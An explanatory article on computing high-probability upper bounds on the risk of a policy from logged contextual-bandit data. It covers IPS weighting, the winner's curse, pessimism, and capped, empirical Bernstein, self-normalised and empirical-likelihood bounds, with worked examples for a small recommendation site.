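# High-probability upper bounds on policy risk: judging a learned policy from logged data before it is deployed

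## What can a log say about a policy that has never been run?

Off-policy evaluation means judging a decision rule from records that a different rule produced. It matters to any organisation that makes the same kind of choice thousands of times a day, such as which article to put at the top of a page or which advertisement to serve. Such an organisation usually has a rule in operation, a large log of that rule's choices and their results, and a new rule that it hopes is better. A high-probability upper bound on policy risk is a limit, computed from the log, on how badly the new rule could do on average, with a stated chance of error.

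The direct way to judge a new rule is an A/B test, which sends some live visitors to the new rule and the rest to the old one. A/B tests take time and money, and a bad new rule can harm the people who receive it. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists applications hindered by this concern, including patient diagnosis and the automatic administration of the anaesthetic propofol. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a process for recommender systems in which candidate policies are evaluated on the historical log before they are tested on live visitors.

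### A shop, a visitor and an item

In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published about 26 million records of recommendations made by ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest fashion shopping site. Each record contains some features of the visitor (age, gender, past clicks), the item shown, whether the visitor clicked, and the probability with which the system chose that item.

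Those entries supply most of the vocabulary. The visitor's features are the context, x. The item is the action, a. The click is the reward, r, which equals 1 for a click and 0 otherwise; other applications allow anything between 0 and 1. A policy, π, is a rule that gives, for each context, the probability of taking each action. The logging policy, π₀, is the one that was running when the site collected the data, and the recorded probability π₀(a|x) is the propensity of the action. The target policy is the new one, which nobody has run. (The real site shows three items at a time. One is enough here.)

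Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where the player pulls one arm and sees one payout. They make the simplifying assumptions that visits are independent draws from one fixed population and that an action affects only the visit in which it happens. Policies that act over many steps, where each action alters the next situation, are harder to judge from a log.

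Different fields use different names for these concepts. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) notes that the logging policy is also called the "behavior policy", and that the propensity is the same quantity that causal-inference researchers use for treatment assignment. Rawat also distinguishes two terms that people tend to confuse. "Off-policy" means only that the data came from a different policy than the one under study, while "counterfactual" means that the question concerns outcomes under the policy that did not run. Answering that question from the data requires assumptions that neither term implies, mainly that the recorded context accounts for whatever influenced both the action and the outcome. This assumption holds by construction if a computer picked the action at random, with known probabilities that depended only on the recorded context, but it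 may well fail if a doctor picked the action.

### The outcomes that nobody recorded

If a site showed a visitor a coat instead of shoes, the log records her response to the coat but not how she would have responded to the shoes. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) faced this problem with Yahoo's front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. They called such data "partial-label" and identified this as the key difference from ordinary supervised learning. Someone testing a program that labels photographs has the right label for every photograph and can score any new program on the same set, whereas someone testing a news policy has a reader's response only where the new policy makes the same choice as the old one.

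One remedy, called the direct method, is to fit a statistical model that predicts the missing responses and then score the target policy on the predictions. This works well if the model is accurate, but as Saito and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell from the data how wrong the model is. The method is therefore hard to use when a guarantee is needed.

Another approach is to keep only the records where the two policies choose the same action, and average their rewards. Li and colleagues proved that this is sound when the logging policy chose uniformly at random among K actions. The records kept then have the same distribution as records from a live run, though only about one in K is kept. However, few businesses want to serve random content for long. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* makes this point for streaming services, where the logging policy should not earn much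 less than the production system. Real logging policies therefore show some items more often than others, and the records in which they showed a given item over-represent the visitors to whom they were more likely to show it. A plain average over those records can be badly off, and the remedy is to weight them.

### Value, risk and the IPS estimate

The value of a policy, V(π), is the average reward it would earn if deployed. If r(x,a) is the mean reward of action a in context x, then V(π) is the average of Σₐ π(a|x) r(x,a) over contexts.

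Much of the literature on bounds uses costs instead of rewards. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) uses costs between −1 and 0, so that a click has cost −1 and no click has cost 0. The risk R(π) is the expected cost, so R(π) = −V(π), and a policy with value 0.60 has risk −0.60. Lower risk is better, with −1 the best possible and 0 the worst.

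The importance weight of a record is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by its propensity:

w = π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

The inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate of the value is the average of reward times weight over the n records in the log:

IPS estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

If the target policy would take an action ten times as often as the logging policy did, each record of that action gets weight 10, so it counts as ten records. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, trace this weighting back at least to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

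The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many logs equals the true value. The proof takes two lines. Fix a context x and average over the actions that the logging policy might take:

E[w r | x] = Σₐ π₀(a|x) · [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · r(x,a)

= Σₐ π(a|x) · r(x,a)

The propensity cancels, leaving the target policy's mean reward in context x. Averaging over contexts then gives V(π). The argument uses only the recorded propensities and no model of the visitors.

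The estimate does need overlap, meaning that in any context the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. Otherwise the corresponding term drops out of the first line, and since rewards are never negative, the estimate is too low on average or, at best, unchanged. The calculation still runs without error because, as Thomas and colleagues observe, an action with zero propensity never enters the log and so never causes a division by zero. Agarwal and Kakade note that if the two policies systematically disagree on a fraction ε of contexts, a bias of order ε is in general unavoidable, whatever the estimator. They also caution that the estimate concerns what would have happened had the target policy run while the log was being collected, so it serves as a forecast only if visitors and their tastes stay the same.

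### A log of 1,000 records

A small site might have a log of 1,000 visits and 400 rewards. The logging policy gave action A a propensity of 0.1 on every visit. It took A 100 times, and 60 of those visits ended in a reward. The target policy always takes A, so a record with A has weight 1/0.1 = 10, and every other record has weight 0.

| Recorded action | Records | Rewards | Weight | Rewards × weight |
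|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Any other | 900 | 340 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole log | 1,000 | 400 | | 600 |

The IPS estimate of the target policy's value is 600/1,000 = 0.60, or a risk of −0.60. The log records the logging policy's own performance, so its value can be estimated without reweighting, as 400/1,000 = 0.40. By these estimates, the target policy would earn 50% more reward than the logging policy. But the 0.60 comes entirely from 60 of the 400 rewards in the log, each of which adds 0.01.

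Here the plain average over the records with A, 60 out of 100, gives the same answer because the propensity never varies. If the propensity does vary, the two estimates can differ. Suppose half the visitors are keen shoppers, to whom the logging policy shows A with probability 0.16, and the other half are browsers, to whom it shows A with probability 0.04. It then takes A 80 times with keen shoppers, for 56 rewards, and 20 times with browsers, for 4. The plain average is still 60/100 = 0.60. But the weights are now 1/0.16 = 6.25 and 1/0.04 = 25, so the IPS estimate is (56 × 6.25 + 4 × 25)/1,000 = 0.45. The IPS estimate is the better guide, because a policy that always takes A would face as many browsers as keen shoppers. A log is therefore much more useful if it includes propensities. From here on, the propensity of A is again fixed at 0.1.

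### What an upper bound on risk is

An estimate is a single number with no margin attached. A risk upper bound is a number U, also computed from the log, that satisfies

P( R(π) ≤ U ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is an error probability that the analyst picks beforehand, often 0.05. Since R(π) = −V(π), the inequality R(π) ≤ U is the same as V(π) ≥ −U. A statement that the risk is at most −0.3 and a statement that the value is at least 0.3 are therefore one statement. Some authors prefer the second form: Thomas and colleagues derive lower bounds on performance, and so do Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*. Their results and those of Sakhi and colleagues answer the same worry, which is that the policy might turn out worse than it looks.

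A procedure that ignores the log and always returns U = 0 satisfies the definition, because no risk exceeds 0, but the bound is useless. The hard part is to get U well below 0 while keeping the probability that the risk exceeds U at most δ.

The probability in that promise comes from the log, which is random, while the target policy and its true risk are fixed. Suppose the small site repeated its data collection 10,000 times, with 1,000 visits each time and the same logging policy. In one log, A might come up 93 times with 51 rewards, for an IPS estimate of 0.51. In another, it might come up 108 times with 70 rewards, for an estimate of 0.70. Each log would give its own bound, and with δ = 0.05, at most about 500 of the 10,000 bounds would fall on the wrong side of the true value.

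The 95% in a 95% bound describes how often the method gives a true bound over many studies, provided that all its assumptions hold. The site has only one log, and the bound from that log is already either true or false, so a 95% bound of −0.3 does not mean "there is a 95% chance that the risk is at most −0.3". *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, makes the same correction for confidence intervals. Calculating a probability for this one result would also require a prior distribution, which states how plausible each possible value was before the data came in.

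Experts get this wrong about as often as beginners. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret these statistics. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% confidence interval, all false according to the answer key. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire, so the 2% figure is somewhat uncertain, but later studies that asked different questions also found widespread misunderstanding.

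δ limits the probability that a single policy's bound fails, not the share of policies whose bounds fail. If an analyst computes bounds for 20 policies from the same log, each with δ = 0.05, the number that hold need not be 19, because all 20 depend on the same records. If visitors happened to click on A unusually often that week, every policy that favors A looks better than it is, and the bounds for those policies can fail together. Each bound limits the average over all visitors, not the outcome for any one of them, so δ is not a share of visitors either.

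### Evaluating, selecting and learning

People use logs for three kinds of task, which Sakhi and colleagues treat separately. In evaluation, the analyst wants to know the risk of a single policy, such as "always take A", that was fixed before she looked at the data.

In selection, she has a finite list of candidate policies, such as "always take A" and "take A for returning visitors only", and wants the best of them. Kuzborskij and colleagues score each candidate from the log and pick the one with the highest score. They argue for using a lower bound on the policy's value as the score, rather than an estimate of the value, because they found that selecting by estimates can lead to dramatic losses.

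In learning, the analyst has no list of candidates and instead searches every policy that a given formula or neural network can express, usually an infinite number, for the one with the lowest risk. Agarwal and Kakade remark that one could in principle treat learning as repeated evaluation, scoring every policy in the class and keeping the best, but that the computation would be very inefficient. There is also a statistical obstacle, because the guarantee about δ, as defined above, covers only a single policy chosen without looking at the log. A policy that wins a search has won partly because that particular log happened to favour it, so selection and learning need bounds that hold for all the candidates at once.

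## Why is an estimate of the risk not enough?

The IPS estimate is unbiased, so its errors average out over many logs. But an analyst has only one log, and an unbiased estimate from a single log can be useless.

Suppose the small site also stocks an item B, which the logging policy shows with probability 0.001 on every visit, and a new target policy always shows B. Half of all visitors would respond to B, so the target policy's true value is 0.5 (a risk of −0.5), but nobody at the site knows this. In 1,000 visits, the logging policy shows B once on average. A record of B has weight 1/0.001 = 1,000, so each rewarded one adds 1,000/1,000 = 1 to the IPS estimate, and every other record adds nothing. The estimate is therefore the number of rewarded records of B. A visit produces one with probability 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, so the chance that 1,000 visits produce none, making the estimate 0, is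 0.9995 to the power 1,000, or about 0.61.

| Rewarded records of B | IPS estimate of the value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.303 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.076 |
| 3 or more | 3 or more | 0.014 |

These estimates average 0.5, but each one is at least 0.5 away from that average. In 61% of logs the estimate is 0, which makes the policy look as bad as possible, and in 30% it is 1, which makes the policy look perfect. In the other 9% it is 2 or more, which the policy's true average reward cannot be, because no reward exceeds 1.

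The usual error bar can miss this problem because it is calculated from the spread of the weighted rewards. In 61% of logs, all 1,000 weighted rewards are 0, so the error bar has zero width even though the estimate's true standard deviation is about 0.71. For a policy that always takes one action, with propensity p and value v, the variance of the estimate from n visits is (v/p − v²)/n. The standard deviation for the policy that always chooses A (p = 0.1, v = 0.6) is therefore only 0.075. The site would need about 89,000 visits to evaluate the policy for B as precisely.

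### Heavy-tailed weights

The weighted reward for B is 0 on 1,999 visits out of 2,000 and 1,000 on the other. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because a few very large values account for much of the average. A given log may contain none of these values or too many.

Thomas and colleagues measured such a distribution on the mountain-car task, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A run lasted up to 20 steps, and its weight was the product of the weights at each step. Over 100,000 simulated runs, the weighted return averaged about 0.191, on a scale where true performance lies between 0 and 1. The largest value they observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion, and a single run at that maximum would have raised the average of all 100,000 by about 25,000. Such a wide range also makes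 the simplest bounds useless. Even a weight of 3 at each of 20 steps multiplies to 3.5 billion. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this exponential growth the "curse of horizon".

A single decision can be as bad if there are enough actions. At the advertising company Criteo, an action is a ranked list of products, and there are about 9 billion ways to choose and order 5 products out of 100. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) examined the weights from one production test there. They tried capping, which lowers every weight above some limit to that limit, reducing variance but adding bias. To detect a 1% improvement, they needed a limit below 100 to control the variance and above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.

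*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that in many settings the number of records needed is around e to the power D, where D is the average logarithm of the weight over the actions that the target policy would take (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies). With far fewer records, the estimate is still unbiased but can be far off with high probability. For B every weight is 1,000, so the rule gives 1,000 records, which is about what the site's log holds. For A it gives 10, a hundredth of the log. The rule is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

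### The winner's curse

The problem is worse when the site chooses among several policies. Suppose it compares twenty candidates, each of which always shows its own rare item, with propensity 0.001 and true value 0.5. Each candidate has a 9% chance of an estimate of 2 or more, so the chance that at least one estimate is that high is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. The highest of the twenty estimates averages about 2.1.

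If we add "always take A", which has a true value of 0.60, to the list, its estimate usually falls between 0.45 and 0.75. It therefore loses whenever any rare item has a rewarded record, which happens in all but about one log in 22,000. Choosing a policy worth 0.5 instead is only a small loss. But if the rare items are worth only 0.1 each, at least one of them still gets an estimate of 1 or more in 86% of logs, and the site then replaces a policy worth 0.40 with one worth 0.10. Picking the highest estimate favours the policies whose values are estimated least accurately from the log, and rounding impossible estimates down to 1 does not help, because 1 still beats 0.60.

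This is the winner's curse, named after auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option should be expected to be worth less than its estimate. In the paper's illustration, quoted in the reference article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the error in each estimate has standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

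*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when the selection uses fresh data:

overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between candidates, and κ is the average maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of candidates (κ is 0.85 for three candidates and 1.87 for twenty). The overstatement grows only slowly with the number of candidates, and noise matters more. For the twenty rare items worth 0.5, h² is 0 and σ is 0.71, so the formula gives 1.3. The actual overstatement is 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6, because their errors have a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

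The same paper points out that the bias appears even with one candidate if the analyst accepts it only when it looks like an improvement. If the candidate is worse than the current policy by one standard deviation of the noise, its estimate is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average in the cases where it is accepted.

Choosing the policy on one half of the log and estimating its value on the other half removes the bias but leaves a smaller sample for each step. With 500 records held out, the estimate for B (at its original value of 0.5) is 0 with probability 0.78 and at least 2 otherwise. An unbiased estimate of the winner also doesn't make it a better choice. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this objection to methods that correct the winner's estimate after the fact, because they do not help to find a more effective policy if the chosen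 one is ineffective. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting all the estimates by Bayesian methods, which requires a prior view of how good the options are likely to be.

Replacing the weights with a predictive model does not avoid the winner's curse either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no rule could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. They then applied a published method that uses one model to choose the assignments and to predict their results. It reported a gain of about 60%, in line with the 22–75% reported in studies of real refugee data, because the optimisation had favoured assignments for which the model's predictions were too high. They also show that using separate models trained on separate data can still give wrong estimates, because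 the models may have systematic errors that more data splitting does not remove. Of the 55 papers they collected from the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated policies with a model in this way. This does not show that the gains reported in published studies are false, and the team behind one of the refugee studies has since established gains without relying on a model.

### Unequal costs of error

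A wrong estimate can lead a site to deploy a policy worse than its current one, or to miss a better one. Counting only rewards, the two mistakes can be equally large. If the current policy averages a reward of 0.40 per visit, then over 100,000 visits, replacing it with one that averages 0.20 loses 20,000 rewards, and failing to adopt one that averages 0.60 forgoes 20,000.

The two mistakes differ in whom they harm and whether the site can correct them. If the site keeps its current policy, its visitors are no worse off than before, and it can collect more records of A and decide again next month. Deploying a worse policy harms people who were better off without it. Jiang and Xie give the examples of clinical trials and online education, where these people are patients and students. The recorded reward may also understate the harm, since a count of clicks leaves out the customers who never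 return. This argument depends on the current policy being tolerable. If a hospital's present treatment is poor, missing an improvement harms patients too.

Selection adds a second asymmetry, which holds even if a reward lost and a reward forgone count the same. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a general inequality for anyone who picks the option with the highest score. Write V̂ for the score, π* for the truly best policy and π̂ for the one chosen. Then

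V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ min over π of { [V(π*) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)] } + max over π of [V̂(π) − V(π)]

The left side is the value lost by choosing π̂. The minimum is small if at least one good policy is not badly underestimated. The maximum is the largest overestimate on the list. An analyst can therefore underestimate nineteen of twenty good policies with little harm if the twentieth gets a fair score, but one large overestimate can get a bad policy chosen. Buckman and colleagues add that in most real problems bad policies far outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them, so the policy with the inflated score is probably bad.

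Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward can fail even when no importance weights are involved. Suppose one action succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 records, while 999 others succeed 1% of the time and have one record each. At least one of the 999 will almost certainly have succeeded on its only trial, which gives it a perfect average, so choosing the action with the highest average would select it over the good one.

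### When an estimate is enough

An estimate is enough if overlap is good, the decision is easy to reverse and a live test follows. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) uses estimates from the log only to shortlist policies for the A/B test. The site could show A to 1% of its visitors for a week based on the 0.60 estimate alone, and it would lose little if that estimate were wrong.

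How much overlap is enough depends on the size of the improvement. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, studied push notifications at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where the logging policy chose among five messages with nearly equal probability. No weight in such a log is much above 5, yet they warn that the noise can be much larger than any plausible gain. If 1% of users respond and the hoped-for gain is a tenth of that, it takes about 200,000 records to reduce the estimate's standard deviation to half the gain. They also found that a carelessly computed confidence interval can make every candidate look significantly better when none is. They treat a good offline result only as permission to run a live test.

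Live tests can also harm people if the shortlisted policies are bad. Kiyohara and colleagues construct two estimators with identical scores on three standard measures of accuracy. The first underestimates some of the best policies, and the second overestimates some poor ones. Each estimator's shortlist of three contains the best policy, so the final choice is equally good, but the second shortlist exposes visitors to worse policies during the live test.

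### Pessimism

For decisions that are harder to undo, the analyst can judge each policy by the worst performance compatible with the log and choose the one whose worst case is best. This principle, called pessimism, means choosing the policy with the lowest upper bound on risk. Sakhi and colleagues build their methods on it.

Suppose the log contains one rewarded record of B, so that B has an estimate of 1.0 against 0.60 for A. A policy worth only 0.05 would produce at least one such record in about 5% of logs, so B could still be a very poor policy. A pessimist chooses A because the evidence for it is much stronger. If A were worth only 0.40, no more than the current policy, 60 or more rewarded records would appear in only about one log in 650.

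The guarantee behind this choice takes one line to prove. Let L(π) = −U(π) be the lower bound on a policy's value, suppose that the bounds for all candidates hold at once, and let π̂ now be the policy with the highest L. Then

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*), and so V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*)

The first step holds because L is a valid lower bound, and the second because π̂ has the highest one. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's value and its lower bound. Jiang and Xie contrast this with choosing by estimates, where the guarantee depends on the worst error across all candidates. If the log has little information about the best policy, the same argument guarantees that π̂ is nearly as good as any other policy whose value can be estimated well from the log. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that a pessimistic method needs overlap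 only for the best policy, whereas the usual guarantees for choosing by estimates need it for every policy under consideration. Large classes of policies often violate that requirement.

Pessimism is not the best rule for every log. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared it with choosing the highest average and with optimism, which chooses the highest upper bound on value. All three do about equally well in the worst case, but each can beat the others on some problems. For example, optimism does better than pessimism when the log has many records of bad actions and few of good ones, because pessimism chooses a well-recorded bad action.

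Xiao and colleagues still find reasons to prefer pessimism when there are many actions. Pessimism does well if the log has many records of at least one good action, whereas optimism needs many records of all the bad ones. If the well-recorded actions are a random subset of the k actions, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism with probability at least 1 − 1/k. A business whose current policy is already decent is likely to have a log on which pessimism does well.

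The amount subtracted for caution has to differ from policy to policy. Buckman and colleagues note that "blind pessimism is not helpful", because subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. The deduction for B must be much larger than the deduction for A, because only one rewarded record supports B's estimate, while sixty support A's.

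## How is an upper bound on risk computed from a log?

Most methods estimate the policy's value and subtract a margin for sampling error, which gives a lower bound on the value and so an upper bound on the risk. The methods differ mainly in what the margin depends on.

The weighted reward of record i is Xᵢ = wᵢrᵢ, and the IPS estimate X̄ is the average of these weighted rewards. For the policy "always take A", 60 of the 1,000 weighted rewards are 10 and the rest are 0, so X̄ = 0.60.

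### Hoeffding: the largest possible weight

The simplest bound uses an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963. It requires only that the weighted rewards are independent and lie between 0 and a known limit b. The chance that X̄ exceeds the true value by t or more is then at most exp(−2nt²/b²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

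V(π) ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For A, the largest possible weighted reward is b = 1/0.1 = 10. With δ = 0.05, the deduction is 10 × √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 0.387, so the value is at least 0.213 and the risk is at most −0.213.

Four times as many records would halve the deduction, but it is also proportional to the largest weight that could occur, even if that weight never appears in the log. For item B, with propensity 0.001, the deduction is 38.7, which is useless for a value between 0 and 1. The deduction also ignores how much the weighted rewards vary, so two policies with the same largest weight get the same deduction, the "blind pessimism" that leaves a ranking unchanged.

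### Empirical Bernstein: the observed variance

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that depends mainly on s², the variance of the weighted rewards in the log:

V(π) ≥ X̄ − √( 2 s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The proof starts from an older inequality of the same form that requires the true variance, which is unknown. It then shows that the true standard deviation is unlikely to be much larger than the observed one. Each of these two statements may fail with probability δ/2, which is why the formula contains ln(2/δ).

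For A, s² is 5.65, the two deductions are 0.204 and 0.086, and the bound is 0.310. The formula still includes the limit b, but divides it by about n instead of √n. The last term also handles the 61% of logs that contain no rewarded record of B. The observed variance in those logs is 0, but the last term still deducts 8.6.

Both 0.213 and 0.310 are below 0.40, the estimated value of the current policy. Part of the shortfall comes from the inequalities rather than the data. Each weighted reward for A is either 0 or 10, so the number of rewarded records follows a binomial distribution, and an exact calculation gives a lower bound of 0.48. If the weights vary, the analyst first has to convert them to two values. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019) describes a version that randomly rounds each weight to 0 or to the largest possible weight,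 which makes the interval much wider.

### Capping the weighted rewards

A small group of unusual visitors can make both the Hoeffding and the empirical Bernstein bound useless. Suppose 1% of the site's visitors come from abroad, and the logging policy shows them A with probability 0.001. The limit b then rises from 10 to 1,000, and the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound rises from 0.086 to 8.6, even if the log contains no foreign visitor who saw A.

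The remedy is to cap each weighted reward Xᵢ at c, which gives Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). The Yᵢ lie between 0 and c, so the formula applies with c in place of b. If the site had fixed c = 10 in advance and the log held the same 60 rewarded records, the bound would again be 0.310.

This is valid because Y is never larger than X, so the mean of Y is at most the mean of X, which is at most V(π). Any lower bound on the mean of Y is therefore also a lower bound on V(π). The bias from capping can only make the policy look worse, and the analyst doesn't need to know its size. Missing overlap also lowers the mean, and Thomas and colleagues show that their capped bound is still valid in that case.

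Many implementations cap the weight alone. Sakhi and colleagues found that it is better to cap the product of weight and reward, which makes a difference when rewards are not just 0 or 1. A record with weight 50 and reward 0.1 has a weighted reward of 5. A cap of 10 on the product leaves it alone, while a cap of 10 on the weight reduces it to 1. They also derived a capped bound that uses the average of Y² instead of the variance:

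V(π) ≥ Ȳ − (λ/2) × (average of Y²) − ln(1/δ) / (λn), with c = 1/λ

They proved that, for a suitable λ of order 1/√n, a slightly sharper form of this bound is tighter than empirical Bernstein. On the site's log, λ = 1/√1,000 gives a cap of about 32, which changes nothing. The two deductions are 0.095 each, and the bound is 0.41. Logarithmic smoothing, from the same paper, and implicit exploration, which adds a constant to every propensity, reduce large values gradually. Like the cap, they bias the estimate toward higher risk.

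### Why capping is unsafe for positive costs

Suppose the site wants to limit complaints, so it codes a complaint as a loss of 1 and no complaint as 0. Of the 100 visitors who saw A, 20 complained, so the IPS estimate of the complaint rate is 20 × 10/1,000 = 0.20. With a cap of 5, the estimate is 0.10. As records accumulate, the capped estimate settles at half the true rate, and an upper bound built on it eventually falls below the true rate. This happens because capping always pulls the estimate towards 0, which is the best possible result on this scale.

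To fix this, the analyst subtracts 1 from every cost before weighting. A complaint now has a cost of 0 and a visit without one has a cost of −1, so capping pulls the estimate towards the worst result. The 80 visitors who did not complain contribute −5 each, for an average of −0.40. Adding the 1 back gives an estimated complaint rate of 0.60, which is far too high, but overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it. The subtraction has to come before weighting, because subtracting 1 from the finished estimate of 0.10 and adding it back would just give 0.10 again.

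This is why Sakhi and colleagues use costs between −1 and 0. Karampatziakis and colleagues get an upper bound on value the same way. They replace each reward r with 1 − r, compute a lower bound, and subtract it from 1. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) also uses one capped quantity for lower bounds and a different one for upper bounds.

The shift loosens the bound when the harm is rare. If only one of the 100 visitors who saw A had complained, the shifted calculation would be based on the 99 who did not, each with weight 10. The empirical Bernstein upper bound on the complaint rate would then be 0.35. Without shifting or capping, the same inequality gives 0.12, which is valid here because the site knows that no weight exceeds 10. This unshifted calculation can't be used if the largest weight is unknown. In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*,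 Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) call an upper bound for non-negative variables without a limit "nontrivial" and do not pursue it.

### Choosing the cap

A high cap makes the deduction large, and a low cap removes too much of the reward. The best cap depends on the data, but the proof holds only if the cap is chosen without looking at the records used to compute the bound. If an analyst tried a hundred caps on the same log and kept the highest bound, the winner's curse would apply to caps as it does to policies. The highest bound is wrong whenever any of the hundred is wrong, so the error probability could exceed δ.

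Thomas and colleagues therefore split the log. They use one twentieth of the records to predict the bound that the rest would give with each cap. They choose the cap with the highest predicted bound and compute the actual bound from the remaining records only.

They tested the method on their 100,000 mountain-car runs, for which the estimate was 0.191, and obtained these 95% lower bounds:

| Method | What drives the deduction | Lower bound |
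|---|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein | The cap and the variance after capping | 0.154 |
| Anderson | The largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | The largest possible value, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | The largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |

The best cap was about 100. The capped bound differs from the estimate by only about 0.04, whereas the two uncapped bounds that depend on the largest possible value are vacuous even with 100,000 runs.

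Anderson's method uses the whole distribution of weighted rewards. It takes the share of records at or below each value, raises every share by a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2n), and computes the mean of the resulting distribution, which is a lower bound on the true mean. On the site's log, 94% of the weighted rewards are 0. The margin of 4.3 percentage points raises this to 98.3% and leaves 1.7% at 10, so the bound is 0.17. This is worse than Hoeffding's 0.213. The method helps only when the largest possible value is far above any observed value, and it requires all records to come from one logging policy.

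### Self-normalised weights

The bounds so far ignore a useful fact: if overlap is complete, the weights have a mean of exactly 1. In a log where A happens to come up 108 times with 70 rewards, the weights average 1.08, so the IPS estimate of 0.70 is partly an accident of how often A appeared. The self-normalised estimate corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

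This gives 70/108 = 0.65. The estimate can never exceed 1, but it is slightly biased, and it needs a different kind of bound because its terms are no longer independent. Kuzborskij and colleagues derived one of the form

V(π) ≥ β (V̂ − ε) − √(x/2n), with δ = 2e⁻ˣ

The deduction ε measures how sensitive the estimate is to single records. For each record, the method bounds how far the estimate could move if the logging policy had drawn a fresh action for the same visitor. The sum of the squares of these bounds, called an Efron–Stein estimate of the variance, determines ε. This sum does not depend on the rewards, so a computer can estimate it by simulation from the two policies and the recorded contexts. The factor β, which is at most 1, corrects for the bias and comes from the same simulation. The last term allows for the chance that the log contains an unusual set of visitors.

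In a test with 10,000 simulated records, this bound was considerably tighter than three other finite-sample bounds for δ up to 0.1. It was still not close to the true value, and it never exceeded that value in 100 repetitions, which suggests that it is looser than necessary. It also performs poorly on small logs. The 10,000 simulated records were equivalent to about 655 records collected under the target policy, but the site's log is equivalent to only 100 for judging A. The formula then gives an ε of about 0.60, as large as the estimate itself, so the bound is 0.

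The guarantee is also narrower than it first appeared, because the original proof contained an error and the corrected version assumes that exactly one action earns a reward in each context. This holds for a classification task with one right label, but it may well fail for a shopper, who could like both the coat and the shoes.

### Empirical likelihood

Karampatziakis and colleagues ask which populations could plausibly have produced the log, and take the least favourable of them. The calculation has four steps:

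1. Consider every possible joint distribution Q of weights and rewards.
2. Keep only those in which the mean weight is 1.
3. Calculate how probable each remaining Q makes the log, and discard any whose log-likelihood is more than a fixed threshold below the best one. For a one-sided 95% bound the threshold is 1.35, half of a chi-square quantile.
4. Report the smallest mean of weight times reward among the distributions that are left.

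The search over all the distributions reduces to a convex optimisation with three variables. Q may also put some probability on the smallest or largest possible weight, even if the log doesn't contain it. This keeps the lower bound below 1 when every recorded reward is 1.

For the site's log, the second step fixes the probability of A at 0.1, so only A's success rate is uncertain. The method finds that the lowest rate compatible with 60 rewards in 100 trials is 0.52. An exact binomial calculation on the same records gives 0.51, so the approximation is slightly too optimistic here.

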